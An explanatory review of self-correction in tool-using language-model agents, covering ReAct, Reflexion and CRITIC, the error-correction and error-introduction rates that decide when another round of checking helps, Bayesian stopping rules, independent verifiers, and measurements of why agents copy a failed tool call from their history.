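# Self-correction loops in tool-using language-model agents and the loss of the original question

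## How does a tool-using agent work, and how does it correct itself?

A tool-using agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. It chooses a tool, such as a web search or a computer command, reads what the tool returns and chooses again, until it gives an answer. Companies and researchers use these agents to look up facts, repair software and operate websites. Tools fail and models make mistakes, so an agent usually checks and revises its work as it goes.

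Each attempt, error message and critique is added to the text that the agent reads next. After a run of difficulties, that text includes a long record of them, and the agent sometimes repeats a call that has just failed, reopens an answer it had already settled, carries an old mistake into a new attempt, or answers something other than what the user asked. Two explanations for why an agent loses the question are easily confused. The cause may be the length of the record itself, or it may be particular content, above all failed attempts. The two causes need different fixes, because halving the record helps little if the failed attempt is in the half that remains.

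### What the model reads

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted into numbers, and it produces its output one token at a time. The text it reads before producing an output is its context. Every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens in one call. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's description of OpenAI's coding agent, Bolin (2026) notes that this limit covers both input and output. Anthropic's Claude models have windows of up to a million tokens.

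The model keeps no memory of its own between calls, so its only information about the task so far is the text in its context. A second program, the harness, runs the tool calls that the model requests and assembles the context for the next call.

A mechanism called attention connects the tokens in the context. For each new token, the model gives the earlier tokens different weights, and those with more weight have more influence on the output. The user's question is one short passage among all those that receive weight.

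### The cycle of thought, action and observation

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a pattern that many agents follow, and its name combines "reasoning" and "acting". The model writes a thought, a sentence or two about what to do, and then an action, which the harness carries out. The harness returns the result as an observation, and the model writes its next thought.

For questions about facts, Yao and colleagues gave the model three actions on Wikipedia. "Search" returns the first five sentences of an article, or the names of five similar articles if none matches. "Lookup" searches the page for a given phrase and returns the next sentence containing it. "Finish" submits an answer and ends the run.

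In one worked example written for the model, the task is to find the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building, extends into. The first thought is a plan to search for the orogeny, find the area, and then find its elevation. The first search returns a general description that doesn't mention an eastern sector, so the next action is to look up that phrase, which shows that the sector extends into the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" returns two regions with that name. A search for the American one shows that the elevation rises from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet, and the last action submits that range.

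The context at step *t* is $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, the full sequence of observations *o* and actions *a* so far, and the model draws its next action from a probability distribution $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. Yao and colleagues treat a thought $\hat{a}_t$ as a special kind of action. It extends the context to $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$ but changes nothing in the outside world and returns no observation. A thought, whether good or mistaken, therefore affects the task only because the model reads it later.

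How much the thoughts help is in dispute. With the best prompts, Yao and colleagues got a success rate of 71% on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, against 45% when they removed the thoughts from the worked examples. The gap was much smaller on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, at 27.4% with thoughts and 25.7% without. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) instead attributes the gains on tasks like ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test tasks. The cycle itself is still in use. Bolin describes the same alternation of model output, tool call and result in Codex, which starts from instructions and a list of tool definitions.

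### One growing history

An agent's history is the record of its earlier reasoning, tool calls, results and critiques in the current task. The harness normally builds this history by adding to the end. In Codex, after the model calls a tool to read a file, the harness appends the model's reasoning, the call and the file's contents to the list it sent before, then sends the whole list again. Bolin points out that the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, and that a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

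Codex adds new messages to the end of the prompt instead of editing earlier ones, mostly to save computation. When the beginning of a prompt has not changed, the server can reuse the computation from the previous call, so the work of running the model grows in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of with its square. Even if the working directory changes halfway through a task, the harness leaves the old message about the directory in place and adds a new one at the end.

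If an agent's history is append-only, a failed call stays in it word for word, as a successful one does, along with the error message and any thought that led to the call. The original question also stays, near the top. Even when the agent seems to have forgotten the question, its full text is still in the context, so "losing" the question must mean that the text has less influence on the next step.

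Appending is a choice, however. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of agent designs, write the general case as $M_t = \mu(M_{t-1}, O_t, Z_{t-1}, E_{t-1})$: some function μ combines the old memory with the new observation, the last piece of reasoning and the feedback from the last action. Keeping everything is the simplest such function, and real harnesses depart from it in places:

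- Codex compacts the conversation once it passes a set number of tokens, replacing the history with a shorter list of items that stands in for it.
- Anthropic lets developers clear old tool results, at the price of the reusable computation, as Anthropic's *Context editing* explains.
- Some Claude models drop the reasoning text from a completed round of tool use and others keep it, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*.

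Editing earlier turns, for example to delete a failed attempt from the middle of a run, adds to the developer's bill and has become technically harder on some recent models. With Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, a change that the developer's own program makes to an earlier turn can invalidate the model's stored reasoning in every later turn. For accounts opened since August 31, 2026, Anthropic rejects requests that include invalidated reasoning unless the developer has opted to discard it.

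### Three ways of correcting a mistake

In self-correction, a model revises its own earlier output. The term covers quite different setups, and results from one do not carry over to another.

In intrinsic self-correction, a model tries to correct its first response using only its own abilities, with no new information. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used the term this way in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, and found that the models of the time struggled to do this on reasoning problems. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) uses the same definition, in which one model generates, critiques and revises without tools, reference answers or human comments. An early example is *Self-Refine* (2023), in which a model drafts an answer, writes feedback on the draft and rewrites it, for up to four rounds. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues kept every earlier draft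 and its feedback in the prompt, expecting the model to learn from its mistakes and avoid repeating them.

Other agents correct themselves using outside evidence, as when a coding agent runs a test and reads the error message. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) has the model check its answer with a search engine or a code interpreter, write a critique that includes the tool's output, and use that critique to revise the answer. On factual questions, it allowed up to three corrections and stopped early if the answer stayed the same for two corrections in a row.

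An agent can also abandon an attempt and start over. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the model writes a short diagnosis of a failed attempt, stores it in a memory that usually holds one to three such notes, and tries the task again. In ALFWorld, the agent did this when it had taken the same action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or had taken more than 30 actions.

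These kinds of correction overlap. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of correction methods, lists Reflexion under both intrinsic and external correction. The kinds overlap because "intrinsic" and "tool-guided" describe where the feedback comes from, while "retry after a written critique" describes where the next attempt begins. A Reflexion agent may grade itself or get its grade from outside. In the HotpotQA experiments of Shinn and colleagues, the agent received feedback from the environment after each attempt on whether its answer matched the reference answer. An agent working for a real user seldom gets this feedback.

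The designs also differ in how much earlier work they give the model when it tries again. Self-Refine includes every draft and critique, while CRITIC includes only the latest answer and its critique. A Reflexion agent in ALFWorld starts from a reset game with its notes in memory. An ordinary agent with an append-only history may correct itself in all three ways within one run, and everything it writes in the process stays in the context unless the harness removes it.

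### A failed search for a 1917 community

A short run on a HotpotQA question, reproduced without the search results in *Focused ReAct* (Li, Xu and Chen, 2024), shows how this can go wrong. The question is which 1917 Progressive Era community the Chicago architect Howard Van Doren Shaw designed. The answer is Marktown, a workers' town in East Chicago, Indiana.

The agent starts sensibly, identifying 1917 as the year of the community and searching for Shaw. In its second thought, it gives 1900 as the year of the remodel and decides to search for Marktown, although nothing in the question concerns a remodel. It probably took the date from the article about Shaw, who remodeled a Chicago church in 1900. After searching for Marktown, the agent returns to 1917 as the year of the community and again concludes that it needs to search for Marktown next. It repeats the search, and the run ends in failure.

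Li and colleagues mark the second thought as the place where the model loses focus on the original question, and the repeated search as an action loop. Both labels fit, but the run was more complicated. The stray thought about the remodel led to the right page, and the year from the question was back in the agent's reasoning by the time it repeated the search. The agent also had the name of the right town from its second thought onwards but never submitted it. The loss of focus came after a single search, which is early for an explanation based on length, although we can't tell how much text that search returned without seeing the results.

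The run helps to distinguish four failures. Repeating an action means issuing the same tool call when nothing has happened that could change the result, as with the second search for Marktown. Re-checking an answer means searching again to confirm an answer the agent already has. The second search was also a redundant check if the agent had already taken Marktown to be the answer, but the thoughts that Li and colleagues print do not show whether it had. Copying an old error means repeating a mistake from the history in a later step. The Shaw run contains only a loosely similar case, since the third thought reuses the closing words of the second but corrects the date. Losing the question means taking a step that serves some other aim, as the remark about the remodel seems to.

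An ALFWorld run that Yao and colleagues print in full shows more clearly how an error carries forward. The task was to put a clean knife on a countertop, and the experimenters had restricted the agent's thoughts to its current goal and subgoal. The agent's first thought was that it needed to find a clean knife, when it needed to find a knife and clean it. It put an unwashed knife on the countertop, then kept repeating the same command while the game replied that nothing happened. Yao and colleagues suggest that the early thought may have led the model to treat the knife as already clean. The agent restated its subgoal of putting the knife on the countertop before each repetition, but this did not stop the loop.

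So an agent can repeat itself while still keeping track of what it is trying to do. The other failures can also occur separately. An agent can answer a different question without repeating a call. It can verify a correct answer several times even though the user's wording is still in its context. It can also carry a wrong figure from step to step and give a wrong answer to the question the user asked. When two of the failures appear in the same run, one may have caused the other, or the same stretch of history may have produced both, and it is rarely possible to tell which from a single log. Li and colleagues propose restating the question at every step and also forcing an answer when an action repeats, so it is unclear which change was responsible for the higher accuracy they report.

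## When does another round of checking help, and when should the agent stop?

Forcing an agent to answer as soon as it repeats an action is a crude stopping rule, because it ignores whether the current answer is right. Stopping too early leaves errors the agent could have fixed, while continuing too long uses more compute, lengthens the agent's history, and sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Researchers can measure how often a round of checking fixes a wrong answer or spoils a right one, and derive a stopping rule from those rates.

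### The early debate

The first reports of self-correction in 2023 were encouraging, but Huang and colleagues later found that models struggled with it. They tested GPT-4 on a sample of 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. It solved 191 at first and 183 after one round of intrinsic self-correction. When the experimenters used the true answers to decide which responses it should revise, it reached 195.

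In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) works out how many right answers GPT-4 made wrong and how many wrong ones it corrected to produce these totals. In the ordinary round, it made 8 to 17 right answers wrong and corrected 0 to 9 wrong ones. With the true answers as a guide, it never revised a right answer, so it made none wrong and corrected exactly four wrong ones.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the work to date and found no reliable evidence that prompting a model to critique itself improves its answers in general tasks. Correction did work with reliable outside feedback, and also after large-scale training in self-correction. The survey also criticized the design of several studies that had reported success. Some used the true answers during correction, and others started from weak first answers that were easy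 to improve.

Later results are more mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* found that correction methods can raise accuracy, especially on complex reasoning, but that models already built for reasoning gained little from them and took much longer. A round of self-correction can fix some answers and break others, and whether it helps overall depends on the model and the task.

### Two rates and a break-even rule

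Liu and Meng (2026) describe this balance with a simple model in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*. Every answer is either correct or incorrect, and each round of revision can change which it is. The error correction rate (ECR) is the share of incorrect answers that a round corrects, and the error introduction rate (EIR) is the share of correct answers that it makes incorrect.

Let *A* be the accuracy before the round. Afterwards, the right answers are those that were right and survived, plus those that were wrong and got fixed:

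$$A_{\text{next}} = A(1-\mathrm{EIR}) + (1-A)\,\mathrm{ECR}$$

Subtracting *A* from both sides gives the change in accuracy, $(1-A)\,\mathrm{ECR} - A\,\mathrm{EIR}$. This is positive only if

$$\frac{\mathrm{ECR}}{\mathrm{EIR}} > \frac{A}{1-A}$$

The right-hand side is the ratio of right to wrong answers before the round. An accurate agent has few wrong answers to fix and many right ones to spoil, so another round helps only if the chance of spoiling each right answer is correspondingly low.

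Suppose an agent answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, so *A* is 0.80, and a round of checking fixes 30% of the wrong answers, or 60 of 200. If EIR is 0.05, the round also spoils 40 right answers, and accuracy rises to 0.82. If EIR is 0.10, it spoils 80, and accuracy falls to 0.78. At this starting accuracy, the round breaks even when the fix rate is 4 times EIR. It is 6 times EIR in the first case and 3 times in the second. A developer who counted only the repaired answers would find 60 in both cases and miss the drop in accuracy in the second.

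The same equation shows where repeated rounds lead if the rates stay constant. Accuracy stops changing when the number of repaired answers equals the number of spoiled ones, which happens at

$$A^{*} = \frac{\mathrm{ECR}}{\mathrm{ECR}+\mathrm{EIR}}$$

In the example, the long-run accuracy is about 0.857 with the lower EIR and 0.75 with the higher one. After *t* rounds, the gap between accuracy and its long-run level is the original gap multiplied by $(1-\mathrm{ECR}-\mathrm{EIR})^t$. Yang, Zhang and colleagues had already derived a curve of this form in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025). With the lower EIR, accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.82, then 0.833, then 0.841. The third round takes at least as much computation as the first but raises accuracy by less than half as much.

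The break-even rule also amounts to comparing *A* with this long-run level. With the same ECR and EIR, rounds that help an agent starting at 0.80 would lower an agent starting at 0.90 to 0.885.

Reitich, who derived the rule independently, calculates that the break-even ratio is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a round that changes more than one in 19 correct answers to wrong ones lowers accuracy even if it fixes every error. Stronger models may also correct a smaller share of their errors, because the errors they still make are harder. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2025) found that a weaker model corrected 26.8% of its errors and a stronger one only 16.7%. A checking step that helped an older model can therefore lower accuracy when a stronger model replaces it.

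### Measured rates and a change of prompt

Liu and Meng measured how repeated revision affected the accuracy of seven models on GSM8K, the harder MATH problems and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of inference. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini stayed level. The other four models, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. An EIR of about 0.5% separated these four from the three that did not.

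That boundary is specific to these models and questions. The formula allows a much higher EIR when a model starts with more errors or fixes more of them. But the result shows that even a small EIR can matter when accuracy is high and the rounds repeat. If one round makes 2% of the right answers wrong, accuracy falls by at most two points, but the loss accumulates over later rounds.

The strongest evidence that EIR causes the losses comes from changing the prompt. A "verify-first" prompt, which tells the model to check before revising, lowered GPT-4o-mini's EIR from 2% to zero and turned a 6.2-point loss into a 0.2-point gain. As predicted, the same prompt made almost no difference to models whose EIR was already below the boundary.

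The prompt prevented damage but produced little improvement. Liu and Meng suggest that a real gain requires a higher ECR, which probably has to come from training. They also tried adaptive self-consistency, which halted harmful refinement, but eliciting the model's confidence lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

### What two rates leave out

The model assumes that every right answer has the same chance of being spoiled by another round of checking, and that every wrong answer has the same chance of being fixed. It also assumes that these chances stay the same from round to round and don't depend on the answer's history.

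Some errors are easier to fix than others. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study of repeated program repair with GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, found that recovery depends overwhelmingly on the task. If some errors are easy to fix and others nearly impossible, the first round removes many of the easy ones and ECR falls in the next, which would make the long-run formula too optimistic. EIR can also fall, because the most fragile right answers break first, and that would make the formula too pessimistic.

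Reitich tested whether rates measured on one set of tasks predict results on another. In one experiment, the model Mistral answered arithmetic problems using a worked solution by another model, Llama 3.2. Predictions of final accuracy were off by less than one point on average when the new problems had the same mix of difficulty as the old, but by about seven points when the new problems were all of one difficulty. Measuring the rates separately for each level of difficulty roughly halved the seven-point error.

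The rates also depend on which model supplies the worked solution and which one uses it. With a worked solution from Llama 3.2, Mistral corrected 263 of 500 answers and changed 10 from right to wrong. With one from Mistral, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 answers and changed 114 from right to wrong.

The most important way agents depart from the model is that their context changes between rounds. An earlier version of Liu and Meng's *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?* (2026) defines each round as a fresh call containing the question, the previous answer and a request to refine it. An agent with an append-only history also reads every older attempt and critique, so its EIR in the tenth round may differ from its EIR in the first.

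One experiment gives direct evidence that extra text can raise EIR. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 of its own programs, all of which had passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When Reitich added help written by Mistral and kept the programs, instructions and tests the same, Llama broke 100. The help both lengthened the context and introduced another model's ideas, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of length and content. The experiment also included no failing programs, which the help might have repaired.

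### Stopping when the checker and the repairer both err

A developer can use average rates to decide whether to add a round of checking for every task. An agent in the middle of a run has to decide whether to check one particular answer again, and the check it relies on may itself be wrong.

The simplest automatic stopping rules don't judge whether an answer is correct. A fixed cap ends every loop after the same number of rounds. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, proposes halting when successive drafts stop changing in meaning and their measured quality stops improving. That rule and CRITIC's, which stops once an answer has stayed the same, can save tokens on easy tasks. But a stable answer can be wrong, and a model that changes its answer when asked to refine it may have been right at first.

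Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, propose a rule called VRR-Stop for loops in which a checker accepts or rejects an answer and a repairer revises it. The rule uses four error and repair rates:

- ρ₀ is the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer.
- ρ₁ is the chance that the checker rejects a right answer.
- α is the chance that a repair makes a wrong answer right, the counterpart of ECR.
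- β is the chance that a repair makes a right answer wrong, the counterpart of EIR.

The program keeps a running belief *b*, the probability that the current answer is right. It starts from the usual accuracy of first answers. In each round it asks the checker for *M* separate votes, eight in the experiments, and counts the number *S* that accept. Bayes' rule then turns the belief before the votes, $b^-$, into the belief after them:

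$$b = \frac{b^-(1-\rho_1)^S\rho_1^{M-S}}{b^-(1-\rho_1)^S\rho_1^{M-S} + (1-b^-)\rho_0^S(1-\rho_0)^{M-S}}$$

One more repair would change the probability of a right answer by $(1-b)\alpha - b\beta$, so the loop stops once *b* reaches $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. This threshold equals the long-run accuracy from the two-rate model, but here the loop compares it with *b*, the belief that the current answer is right. If the loop continues, the belief before the next votes becomes $(1-\beta)b + \alpha(1-b)$.

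The stopping point varied widely between two settings in which Wu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. In a favorable setting, repair fixed 42.3% of wrong answers and broke 2.0% of right ones, so the loop should continue until the belief reaches 0.954. In a stress test, repair fixed 32.0% and broke 78.6%, which lowered the stopping point to 0.289. With the stress-test rates and a starting accuracy of 0.70, four accepting votes out of eight give a belief of about 0.27, just low enough to justify a repair. Five votes give about 0.75, so the loop should stop. In the favorable setting, five votes would still justify another repair.

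The stress test is also relevant to the loss of the original question. The experimenters altered a number or condition in the repairer's copy of the problem, while the checker read the original. In one case, the first answer was correct at 75 dollars, based on billing every 10 minutes, but only four of the eight votes were to accept it. The repairer worked competently from its altered copy, which gave the interval as 17 minutes, and changed the answer to 40 dollars. Six of the eight votes were to accept this answer, although it was wrong for the original problem.

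The altered question probably caused most of the damage in this test, although the experimenters also raised the sampling temperature, which makes outputs more random. The test shows what can happen when a repairer works from a distorted question, but not how often agents distort the question themselves.

The final accuracies below come from three of the seven settings in which Wu and colleagues compared the rules. In the "keep-best" column, a separate fallback rule replaces an answer only if the new one receives at least five more votes.

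| Setting | No repair | Five repairs every time | VRR-Stop | Keep-best fallback |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-3B, favorable | 0.740 | 0.875 | 0.845 | 0.810 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, altered question | 0.700 | 0.116 | 0.722 | 0.742 |
| Llama-3-8B, altered question | 0.803 | 0.057 | 0.223 | 0.793 |

The headline improvement of 60.6 points is VRR-Stop's gain over five compulsory repairs in the second row. Few developers would repair every answer five times when each repair is so destructive. VRR-Stop's gain over leaving the first answer alone is 2.2 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. In the favorable setting, where repair seldom does harm, five fixed rounds beat VRR-Stop.

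The Llama row shows the method's main weakness. That checker accepted 39% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones, so its votes barely distinguished between them. VRR-Stop estimates the checker's error rates from patterns in repeated votes, without knowing which answers are right, and these votes had almost no pattern. A larger sample made one estimate worse. The keep-best fallback stayed near the original accuracy because it rarely replaced an answer.

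Forced repair can reduce accuracy even with a good checker. On MATH-500, a separate model trained to judge mathematical reasoning misjudged only about 11% of wrong answers and 12% of right ones, yet five forced repairs reduced accuracy from 0.798 to 0.150. VRR-Stop kept accuracy at its starting level. It needs advance measurements from tasks similar to those the agent will meet, including up to 300 labeled pairs of answers before and after repair.

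### The price of starting another attempt

Retries in a tool-using agent use a lot of compute because each one may repeat a whole sequence of searches and readings. *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026) compared a single ReAct run with four methods that use more compute on the same task, all with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The Reflexion version tried each task up to seven times, with a critique and a new plan after each failure. Majority voting ran the agent three times and chose the most common answer. Another version also ran the agent three times, then used one more call to combine the results into one answer. The version that added the least computation revised the final answer once, using the existing record and no new tool calls. Simhadri tested these versions on HotpotQA, GSM8K and FEVER. In FEVER, the agent decides whether evidence supports a claim.

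| Method | HotpotQA accuracy (tokens per task) | FEVER accuracy (tokens per task) | GSM8K accuracy (tokens per task) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single ReAct run | 38.3% (9,162) | 62.2% (3,508) | 75.7% (3,720) |
| Reflexion | 46.0% (46,567) | 78.4% (18,715) | 84.7% (5,676) |
| One revision | 39.2% (12,399) | 63.7% (5,996) | 85.9% (4,752) |
| Majority of three runs | 44.4% (27,846) | 63.3% (10,752) | 79.2% (11,434) |
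| Combination of three runs | 42.8% (35,398) | 66.7% (15,037) | 87.7% (13,945) |

On HotpotQA, Reflexion raised accuracy by 7.7 points but used about five times as many tokens, or nearly half a million extra tokens for each additional right answer.

The evaluation program also used the true answer to decide when to stop Reflexion, ending the retries as soon as an attempt matched it. A right answer could therefore never turn into a wrong one, as in the version of Huang and colleagues' experiment that used the true answers. The 46.0% is close to the share of questions that the agent gets right at least once in seven guided attempts. Without feedback based on the true answer, an agent would have to recognize the right attempt itself, and Simhadri warns that its accuracy and cost would differ.

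Even recent models have trouble choosing among their own attempts. *The Self-Verification Cliff* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini, given eight tries at each of 86 competition math problems, solved 54.7% of them at least once. When it had to choose among its own solutions, it chose a correct one for only 41.9% of the 86 problems.

On HotpotQA, majority voting came within 1.6 points of Reflexion's accuracy without using the true answers and with far fewer resources. Accuracy varied by more than that between runs with different random seeds, so the table gives no firm reason to prefer Reflexion there. On FEVER, Reflexion led majority voting by 15.1 points, which is too much to attribute to random seeds, but an unknown part of that lead comes from Reflexion's use of the true answers.

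On GSM8K, the single revision raised accuracy by 10.2 points while using 28% more tokens, without access to the true answers. On HotpotQA and FEVER, its gains were within the variation between seeds. Rereading the record can fix an arithmetic error, but it cannot supply a Wikipedia passage that the agent never found. The GSM8K result also suggests that the losses Liu and Meng found on mathematics do not apply in every setting. A model that starts at 75.7% has many more errors to fix than one near the top of the scale, and the wording of the revision step differs between the studies.

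### Checks that bring in new information

A check helps more when it observes the result independently of the reasoning that produced it. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) describes such a check in Leni, a commercial AI business analyst. The agent edits a spreadsheet with a software library that writes formulas but does not calculate them, so it cannot see their results. The harness then opens the file in LibreOffice, a separate office program, recalculates every cell and reads the values back. A small model trained for this compares the values with the task. If it finds a discrepancy, the main model makes a targeted fix and the check runs again, for at most two rounds.

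Dastidar's formula for the value of this loop splits each of the two rates into two probabilities. The share of errors corrected is the chance that the check catches an error multiplied by the chance that the agent then fixes it. The share of right results spoiled is the chance of a false alarm multiplied by the chance that the resulting change does damage. Separating these probabilities helps a developer see whether to improve the check, because it catches too few errors, or the repairer, because it fixes too few of the errors caught.

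The full system solved 91.25% of 400 spreadsheet tasks, against 80.25% for its base model alone. Only 1.5 of those 11 points came from the self-correction loop, and the rest came from prompting and other parts of the harness. The loop caught about 20% of the remaining errors and the agent fixed about 75% of those, which rescued six tasks. No false alarm damaged a correct result. However, about 359 results were already correct without the loop, and spoiling six of them would have canceled the gain.

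When the model that wrote the spreadsheet did the comparison instead of the small checker, the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. Dastidar attributes the drop to losing an independent observer. That is plausible, but the small checker was also trained for this exact comparison. The difference is also only four tasks, and Leni's own developers ran the evaluation.

Other evidence supports a role for independence. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes a 2025 finding that models can correct an error attributed to a user or a tool but systematically fail to correct the identical error in their own output, even though the context contains the same information in both cases.

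That difference may help explain a result that at first seems to contradict the case for an independent checker. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) tested agents on math problems while secretly replacing one tool result with a plausible false one. Without a checking step, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 72.4% of the affected problems and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 81.5%. Both solved all of them when the harness required each agent to reconsider its work before submitting, in the same context, with the false result still there.

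Here the mistake came from outside the model, and the agent could consult the tool again. Of the 55 affected runs in which the agent had to reconsider, 39 included a different tool call after the false result. Another 11 repeated the same call and received the true value, because the experimenters falsified only one result in each run. A permanently broken tool would have returned the same false value again. The experiment also used only 31 problems, which were easy enough for the models to solve without a tool.

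Agents that could choose whether to check did worse, solving around 80% of problems. With an optional reviewer that saw only the problem and the disputed result, the agents checked in some way in 68.5% of runs. They solved every problem in those runs, but only 35.3% in the runs where they didn't check. They may have checked mainly when the error was easy to notice, so requiring them to use that reviewer might not work as well.

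Agents that work in a command line have the opposite habit. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten such agents on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of practical computing tasks. Language-model judges identified the point in each run when the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then rebuilt the state of the computer at that point and ran the official test, to compare what the agent concluded from its own checks with whether the solution worked.

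The agents checked their first complete solution 99.5% of the time. They detected 61.4% of the wrong solutions and repaired 49.4% of those they detected. When a check reported an error, the solution did contain one 92.7% of the time, but when a check reported no error, the solution was right only 51.5% of the time. This gap suggests that agents often wrote tests that covered what they had already thought of and missed the requirement they had overlooked.

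Yet continuing after the first solution raised accuracy by an average of 25.4 points, and all ten agents gained at least 14.6 points. The two-rate model explains how such weak checks can help so much. The reported averages imply that only about three in ten first solutions were right, so the agents had more than twice as many errors to fix as right answers to spoil. Fixing 30% of errors would then raise accuracy even with an EIR that would sharply lower it on GSM8K.

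These agents have good reason to continue after a failed check but little reason to stop after a passed one. Repeating the same kind of check may not help, because an agent's second test may have the same gap as its first. Luo and colleagues instead trained agents to check better. They had a smaller model produce a solution and a stronger one take over to test and repair it, then trained the smaller model only on the stronger model's part of the run. This raised success on TerminalBench by 9.7 to 16.9 points across three versions of Qwen3.5.

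## Why does an agent repeat a tool call it has just seen fail?

Some agents repeat a failed call unchanged. In one run from *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), a comparison of harnesses for small models, a 0.75-billion-parameter model requested a directory listing 274 times, and 273 of the calls were identical. The path failed every time. The harness added each error message to the context, so the request grew by 113 tokens a turn, from 1,844 to 32,767, at which point the run stopped.

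By the end, the context contained hundreds of copies of the same error. The model may have been too weak to understand the message, in which case a clearer message or a stronger model should help. It may also have been copying its earlier calls, since each failed call stays in the context and language models tend to repeat text they have just read. If copying is the cause, a clearer message will do little, because the call is still there to copy. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) measured how much each factor contributes.

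### Corrective gain

Let $p_{\text{before}}$ be the model's probability of writing a particular call just before an attempt that will fail. Let $p_{\text{error}}$ be its probability of writing the same call again once the history includes the call and its error message. Gumaan defines the corrective gain as the fall in log-probability from the first to the second:

$$G = \log p_{\text{before}} - \log p_{\text{error}}$$

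The gain is positive when the record of the failure makes the agent less likely to repeat the call, as developers expect, and negative when the record makes a repeat more likely. It is measured in nats because the logarithms are natural, and a difference of one nat changes a probability by a factor of about 2.72.

The record adds the text of the call and also the information that it failed. To separate the two, Gumaan kept the call in the history but replaced the error with a neutral message, which acknowledged the call without reporting success or failure. If $p_{\text{neutral}}$ is the probability of the call after this message, the negative of the gain splits into a copying term and a meaning term:

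$$-G = \Delta_{\text{copy}} + \Delta_{\text{sem}}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{copy}} = \log p_{\text{neutral}} - \log p_{\text{before}}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{sem}} = \log p_{\text{error}} - \log p_{\text{neutral}}$$

The copying term is the rise in the log-probability of repeating a call when that call is already in the history with a neutral message as its result. The meaning term is the further change when the real error replaces the neutral message. If a model understood the error and acted on it, its meaning term would be large and negative, and could outweigh the copying term.

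The model might read a neutral message such as "Call recorded" as a mild success, which would distort the split, so Gumaan also tried a false message reporting that the call had worked. Comparing the model's behavior after the real error and after the false success, with the same call in the history, shows how much the report of failure affects it.

Most of the measurements come from ToolShed, Gumaan's simulated office with 12 tools for files, contacts, calendars and similar work. Gumaan took correct calls and broke each one in a known way, for example by leaving out a required argument or changing the tool name `find_contact` to `find_contacts`. Six instruction-tuned models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, then assigned probabilities to these fixed calls. Using fixed calls avoids sampling randomness and gives every model the same test, but the failed calls were not the models'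 own mistakes.

### The call matters more than the error message

The gain was negative for all six models, and for each model it was negative on at least 90% of individual calls. It averaged −17.38 nats per call, or about −1.03 nats per token, so each token of the failed call became roughly 2.8 times as likely. Over a whole call, this multiplies to a factor of tens of millions, but any exact string starts with a tiny probability.

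Gumaan therefore compared the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of the four calls' total probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The correct call also became more likely, because it shares most of its words with the failed one, but it gained much less.

Whether the agent would repeat the call depends on the model. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, the models would have reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases on average, compared with none before the failure. The rate was 27% to 43% for the three SmolLM2 models and 3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B would never have repeated the call, although their gains were also clearly negative.

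The copying term accounted for 83% of the effect. The meaning term was small, and on tool calls the real error made a repeat slightly more likely than the neutral message did, when it should have made one less likely. Gumaan suggests that this is because the error message names the tool and the argument again. Even replacing the real error with a false report of success changed the call's log-probability by less than one nat on average, so these models barely distinguished a failed call from a successful one.

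A second test used short Python programs with one deliberate bug and the real output of the Python interpreter. The gain was again close to −1 nat per token in the three models tested. Here the error did push the models away from repeating the faulty program, but the copying term was typically about 60 times as large.

Gumaan then changed one feature of the history at a time. The table averages the results for two models, SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. For these models, the standard record of a failure had raised the log-probability of the failed call by about 19 nats. Positive numbers mean the change made a repeat even more likely.

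| Change to the standard history | Change in log-probability of the failed call (nats) |
|---|---:|
| Shorter error message | −0.28 |
| Longer error message with a hint | −0.20 |
| Error message that quotes the failed call | +0.71 |
| "Do not repeat" instruction | +0.07 |
| Failure placed before the successful steps | −0.88 |
| Same call fails twice | +3.33 |
| Same call fails three times | +4.03 |
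| A different wrong call fails instead | −13.71 |
| Description in place of the call | −16.37 |
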